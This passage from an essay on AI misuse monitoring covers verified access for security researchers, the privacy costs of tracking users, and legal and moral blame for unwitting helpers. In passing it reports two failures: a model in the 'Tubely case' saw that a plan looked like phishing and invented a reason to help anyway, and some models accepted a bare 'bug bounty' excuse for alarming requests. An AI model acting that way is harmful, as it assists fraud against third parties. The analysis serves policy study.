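Security researchers are especially likely to trigger false alarms because they often ask for the same things as criminals. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that its monitors may affect people doing legitimate security work while the company adjusts them. OpenAI lets these people verify their identity and then restricts them less. In April 2026, it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models do to checking who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

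The checks have since become stricter. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members have to show a government ID. Since 1 September 2026 they have also needed a passkey tied to a physical device, which makes it harder for anyone else to use their accounts. Members without one return to ordinary access. Under the current programme, Daybreak, OpenAI also considers applicants' intentions and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a similar arrangement in biology, open to vetted developers and US government partners.

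Verified access can remove many false alarms. If 6,000 of the 9,999 wrongly flagged accounts belonged to security professionals who all had verified access, the monitor would wrongly flag only 3,999 accounts. About 2.2% of its flags would be correct, up from 0.9%. Verification also makes an account's history more informative, since a stateful monitor works only if the company can link a person's messages.

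Applicants describe the defensive work they want to do, so the company learns something about their purpose. It can then notice a later request that doesn't fit the description, which it couldn't do with an anonymous user. But this approach has the same limits as Wybitul's certificates, because a verified person can still have a harmful plan and ordinary requests need no verification.

### Privacy and honest users

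Stateful monitoring requires keeping records of what users say. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and caution against treating their high AUCs as a sign that such monitors are ready to control real traffic. Each wider level of monitoring requires more surveillance. To connect a label request in August with a remark in March, a company has to keep the remark for five months, along with everything else the person said. To connect the work of several people, it has to compare the conversations of everyone who might be involved, nearly all of whom are innocent.

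Some customers pay not to be tracked. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons, unrelated to misuse, to want an AI service that keeps none of its data. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI may limit verified access to its most capable security tools where it doesn't retain the data or where another company's platform hides the user from it. That condition is reasonable for a hacking tool, but applying it to every request that could conceivably be part of a harmful plan would end confidential use of AI.

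Automated methods reduce the intrusion but don't remove it. If software groups conversations into broad topics and employees see only the totals, no employee reads about anyone's illness or divorce, and they can still see that a certain kind of fraud is growing. But to act against a particular person, the company has to look at their account, and by the calculation above, it would look at more than a hundred innocent accounts for every malicious one.

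People who know that a company keeps and reviews their messages may also stop asking honest questions. This is most likely for people whose questions look bad out of context, such as a nurse asking about overdoses, a novelist planning a poisoning, or someone trying to find out whether a relative is being defrauded. A record of a user's most suspicious messages is particularly unfair to them. A jam contest steward who spends the summer learning how people cheat will have a record full of supermarket jam, soaked labels and ways to fool the judges, and a monitor could easily rank the steward as more suspicious than most of the cheats.

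Some of these people will take their questions to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company can read them. People with harmful plans can do the same, as one user in the Talos logs did. This is less of a problem when the best open-weight models are well behind the closed ones, because anyone who switches loses some capability. That loss hardly matters for a task like making a jar label. Much of a plan may also never involve a model. For example, the cheat can buy the jam with cash and soak off the labels at home.

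## Who is answerable when the helper did not know

No monitor will catch every hidden purpose, so some harmful plans will succeed with a model's help. When one does, people want to know who is to blame. They can easily confuse this question with whether the help contributed to the harm, or whether the helper should now change how it helps.

Suppose a cheat wins the jam contest with supermarket jam, and the judges say that the damson branch drawn on the label decided it. The assistant that drew the branch contributed to the result, but it would be odd to blame the assistant. If this happens three years in a row, the company that runs the assistant has a reason to do something about labels, even though the assistant did nothing wrong. Contribution depends on what would have happened without the help, while blame depends mostly on what the helper knew or should have known. Whether the company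 should make a change depends on what the change would prevent and how much it would hinder honest people.

### Innocent agents, accomplices and people who look away

Courts dealt with unwitting helpers long before computers existed. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a woman who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left it on a mantelpiece, where her own five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder. Lawyers call a helper like the five-year-old an innocent agent, someone whose act the law attributes to the person using them.

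Leebig's poisoning in *The Naked Sun* is nearly the same case. He is responsible for it as the poisoner, even though robots carried the poison. In the other killing, the scientist's wife struck her husband herself. The law normally treats an adult's free choice as that adult's own act, so Leebig would answer, at most, for helping or encouraging her.

A language model is not a legal person, so no court can convict it. The user who hid the purpose is the main offender, whether a court regards the model as an innocent agent or as a tool.

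Courts have disagreed about whether knowing about a crime is enough to make a helper an accomplice, or whether the helper must also want the crime to succeed. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), the defendant sold counterfeit notes to a man who resold them. Judge Learned Hand held that Peoni was not an accomplice to the second buyer's possession of the notes, because an accomplice must take part in the crime and wish to bring it about. English judges have not always required that wish. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), the Board's weighbridge operator told a lorry driver that his load was over the legal limit, then gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court held that the Board had aided the offence, although it had no interest in overloaded lorries.

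People sometimes avoid knowledge on purpose. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court treated this wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge, defining it as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

An assistant that draws a damson branch is nowhere near this standard. The model in the Tubely case was much closer, since it had recognised that the plan resembled phishing and then made up a reason to ignore the evidence. A human employee who did that would have trouble pleading ignorance. But someone who merely overlooks a purpose, even carelessly, usually isn't an accomplice, so criminal law is more lenient about overlooked purposes than we'd want a good assistant to be.

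### The English offences of assisting crime

An accomplice in the ordinary sense needs a crime to be an accomplice to. Under older English law, a person who encouraged a crime that never took place could be guilty of an offence, but a person who assisted one could not. Parliament removed this anomaly with the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, which created offences for people who do something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime:

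- Section 44 applies if the helper intends to encourage or assist the crime. It is not enough that the assistance was a foreseeable consequence.
- Section 45 applies if the helper believes that someone will commit the crime and that the act will encourage or assist it.
- Section 46 applies if the helper believes that someone will commit at least one of several crimes, without any belief about which, and that the act will encourage or assist one or more of them.

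*Omar Scott v Director of Public Prosecutions* (High Court of Justice, 2022) shows how ordinary the help can be. Scott had exchanged dozens of calls and texts with an acquaintance who was in prison awaiting trial and had an illegal phone in his cell. The district judge convicted Scott under section 45, reasoning that a prisoner would have no reason to risk keeping a phone if nobody answered his calls. The judge thought it irrelevant whether this prisoner would have kept the phone without Scott's calls. On appeal, the High Court agreed that section 45 can cover encouragement of a crime already under way.

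On the district judge's reasoning, a helper can be guilty without giving any uplift. Phoning an acquaintance is harmless in itself, and Scott's call became an offence only because he knew where his acquaintance was. A person who does a benign part of a harmful plan without such knowledge commits none of these offences, because each requires an intention or a belief.

### Companies whose services wrongdoers use

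A company with millions of customers rarely knows what any one of them is planning, but it may know that some of them intend harm. The leading U.S. decision on this is the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a law that makes people liable for aiding an act of terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and did too little to stop it.

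The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting means consciously and culpably taking part in a wrong to help it succeed. ISIS had used the platforms just as everyone else did, and the recommendation algorithms had shown its videos to people likely to watch them, as they did with cookery programmes. The Court worried that a broader rule would make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods, and postal workers liable for the letters they deliver. It also found that the family had identified no duty requiring a communications service to cut off customers who use it for illicit ends, according to Justia's summary of *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023).

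The Court weighed knowledge and assistance together. If the help is slight, a claimant needs stronger evidence that the helper knew what it was for. If the help is direct and extraordinary, a court can more readily infer that the helper knowingly took part. The Court contrasted the companies with Linda Hamilton, the defendant in a 1983 case, who lived with a burglar and kept his accounts. He went out most evenings and came back with antiques and jewellery, some of which he melted down in the garage. Her books recorded payments from customers but none to suppliers. Bookkeeping is normally harmless, but Hamilton could see signs that the goods were stolen. The judges in that case held her liable for his killing of a man during a burglary, although she hadn't known about the killing.

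An AI company may be more exposed to liability than a social network in one respect, because its model writes the letter or program the user asks for, whereas Twitter passed on what ISIS had written. A court might consider writing the material more substantial assistance and so require less evidence of knowledge, though it would still require some. Justice Jackson called the decision "narrow in important respects" in a concurring opinion quoted by the law firm Akerman, so a case with different facts could end differently.

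Later rulings have made such claims harder to win. The most recent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Over about two years, a firm working for record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices that people were using particular connections to pirate music. According to Sony, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers over piracy in that time, but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies a billion dollars.

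The Court reversed the judgment against Cox. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the ruling seemingly rejects a test that appeals courts had used for over 50 years, which asked whether the provider knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

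Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority's rule too generous to internet providers. Under that rule, Sotomayor wrote, a provider could sell a connection, without being liable, to a customer who says that another company cut him off after years of piracy. *Cox* is a copyright case and doesn't replace *Taamneh*, which interprets an anti-terrorism law, but the law firm Knobbe thinks it could affect generative AI services.

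### Double effect, cooperation and complicity

A helper can escape liability and still have acted badly. Philosophers trace double effect, one of the oldest moral doctrines about side effects, to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence in the *Summa Theologiae*. Aquinas argued that a person may fight off an attacker, even if the attacker dies, if the person intends only to stay alive and uses no more force than necessary. In its usual modern form, the doctrine permits an act with a foreseen bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the person does not intend the bad effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is important enough to justify the bad.

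The robots that served the poison easily meet these conditions, but that tells us little. The doctrine of double effect applies to agents who foresee a bad side effect of their act, and the robots foresaw none, so there was nothing to justify.

The Catholic doctrine of cooperation deals more directly with helping. Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century theologian, called cooperation formal when the helper shares the wrongdoer's bad will, and material when the helper contributes only to the act. Formal cooperation is always wrong, but material cooperation can be permissible if the help is not wrong in itself and the helper has a good enough reason. The reason must be stronger if the wrong is grave or the help is close to it. Theologians debated the case of a servant who holds the ladder while his master climbs through a window to violate a woman. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view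 that a servant who knowingly did this out of fear, such as fear of losing his job, committed no mortal sin.

The robot with the poisoned drink was closer to the crime than the servant with the ladder, because the victim drank what the robot served. If the robot had known about the poison, hardly any reason would have justified serving the drink. Its ignorance excuses it, and that excuse is separate from Liguori's distinction.

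Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that people are complicit if they voluntarily contribute to someone else's wrongdoing and know, or should know, that they are doing so. They don't have to share the wrongdoer's purpose, though it is worse if they do. Complicity also varies in degree, depending partly on how bad the main wrong is and how much the helper contributed to it. Lepora and Goodin think complicity is sometimes the right choice overall. They discuss aid agencies in the camps for Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide, where feeding the refugees also meant feeding the killers who controlled the camps.

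By this standard the robots that carried the poison were not complicit, since nothing suggested to them that the drink was harmful. The robot that gave up its arm is a harder case, because it handed a heavy object to someone in the middle of a furious quarrel, and a careful observer might have foreseen that the person could use it as a weapon. Whether the robot was complicit depends on how much we think a household robot should know about anger.

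### Blame in Claude's constitution

Askell and Carlsmith generally consider harm that Claude causes directly worse than harm that someone else freely chooses to do with its help. They argue that a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, even if both behaved wrongly in some sense. They also hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked, just as we'd blame a financial adviser more for moving a client's money into bad investments unprompted than on the client's instructions.

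The lockpicking class is a good comparison for dual-use information, because the teacher knows how burglars could use what they learn. Helping with a benign part of a harmful plan is closer to the work of a locksmith who repairs the lock on a customer's shed without knowing that the customer keeps stolen bicycles in it. It's hard to see how that locksmith did anything wrong.

They also hold that when someone gives Claude false context to get its help, "at least part of the responsibility" for any resulting harm shifts to that person. In their view, Claude behaves reasonably if it does its best on a sensible interpretation of the information it has, even if that information turns out to be false. This fits the law on innocent agents. But "at least part" means the model may still keep some of the blame, as it should when it accepts a weak excuse for an alarming request. Some models in the Talos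 logs accepted such an excuse when a user merely repeated the words "bug bounty".

The principle that lying shifts responsibility to the liar doesn't cover every hidden purpose, because some people with harmful plans tell no lies. For example, a cheat who asks for a drawing of a damson branch really does want one. Here it's more natural to say that the cheat was responsible all along, because only the cheat knew what the drawing was for.

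In a passage about seizures of power, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help, as soldiers and officials have sometimes done to stop a coup. This safeguard works only if the people involved can tell what they are helping to do. A soldier can see that the crowd in front of him is peaceful, but a clerk typing a list of addresses may not know that the people who live there will be arrested. Many of the scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme didn't know the purpose of their work either, and a model working on one part of a plan can be in the same position.

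### What the developer knows

Someone could accept all of this and object that it excuses only the model. Claude may not know that a particular contestant is a cheat, but Anthropic knows that some of its users are criminals and publishes reports about them. It still offers the model to the public and makes money from it.

The objection is right about the numbers. Suppose that one request in 100,000 serves a harmful plan without any sign of it. A model answering one such ordinary-looking request can be 99.999% sure that it is not helping a harmful plan. A company that answers a million of them should expect to help with about ten, and if the requests are independent, the chance that at least one serves a harmful plan is

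$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.99995.$$

So the model can be almost certain that it isn't helping a harmful plan, while the company can be almost certain that it is.

Legal scholars call the company's knowledge statistical. *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (Kenneth Simons, 2012) contrasts this with individualised knowledge. A firm that puts up many large buildings may be sure that accidents will kill some of its workers, but we judge it differently from a firm that carries on knowing a particular worker is about to die. American tort law draws a similar line. It normally treats people as intending any harm they are substantially certain their act will cause. The third *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, recommends limiting this rule to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in one area. Without some such limit, the law would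 treat every large car manufacturer as intending the deaths it knows its cars will cause.

In her *Cox* opinion, Sotomayor applies the distinction to helpers. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, can count as intending to help with the shooting. Cox knew much less, since it could learn from a notice which connection someone had used for piracy, but not whether the pirate was the subscriber, a teenager in the house or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Sotomayor relied partly on *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), in which Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The Court had little doubt that the manufacturers knew about some illegal sales, but Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers were making them.

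Section 46 of the English Act comes closer to making statistical knowledge a crime. Read literally, it could apply to a developer who believes that people will use its model to commit one or more of several crimes but does not know which. The Court of Appeal has rejected the argument that the section is too vague to comply with human rights law, according to LCCSA's *R v (1) Omar Sadique (2) Zakir Hussain* (2011). Prosecutors would have to list possible crimes in the indictment, and the developer could argue under section 50 that it had acted reasonably. In assessing that defence, a court considers the seriousness of the crimes and the defendant's claimed purpose. The defence would probably protect the developer of a useful general model, but the developer would have to prove that it had acted reasonably.

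The usual reply to the objection is that every maker of a general tool knows some people will misuse it. Knife makers know that a few of their knives will be used to stab people, and phone companies know that drug dealers use phones. This is a convincing defence against the charge of knowingly helping criminals, and the American courts have largely accepted it.

The developer may still need to change what it does. We don't regard car manufacturers as killers when people die in crashes, but we expect them to fit seat belts. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer adds a condition to double effect that soldiers who foresee that an attack will harm civilians must try to reduce that harm, even at some risk to themselves. Similarly, a developer that foresees misuse should be willing to spend money and give up some revenue to reduce it. It need not make its model refuse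 to fix bugs, since that would mostly burden honest programmers rather than the developer.

The comparison with knives also fails for a company that runs a closed model. A knife maker never sees the knife again, whereas the AI company goes on doing the work, can monitor accounts and can stop at any time. It may therefore learn about a particular plan even when the model answering the requests has no information about it. Once a tip or a monitor has identified an account as part of a fraud, the company knows the purpose and cannot use the model's lack of information as a defence. Its position is then much like that of the weighbridge operator with the ticket in his hand.

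If knowledge makes a company answerable, the company has a reason not to look. The rule on wilful blindness helps only a little, because it applies only to someone who already believes that a particular fact is highly probable. A company that keeps no records of a hospital's conversations, to protect patients' privacy, is not wilfully blind. Under the majority's rule in *Cox*, knowledge alone does not make a provider answerable, so the provider does not have this reason to avoid looking, but it also has little incentive to act on what it knows.

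*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known lawsuit over a chatbot's part in a death. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company in August 2025. They allege that he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI's own systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. If this is true, both the model and the company had the information they needed to recognize the danger.

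Developers that publish their models' weights are more like knife makers, since they cannot take the model back or see what people do with it. They need to consider before release, when they have only statistical knowledge, how much misuse they can foresee and what they could do to reduce it.
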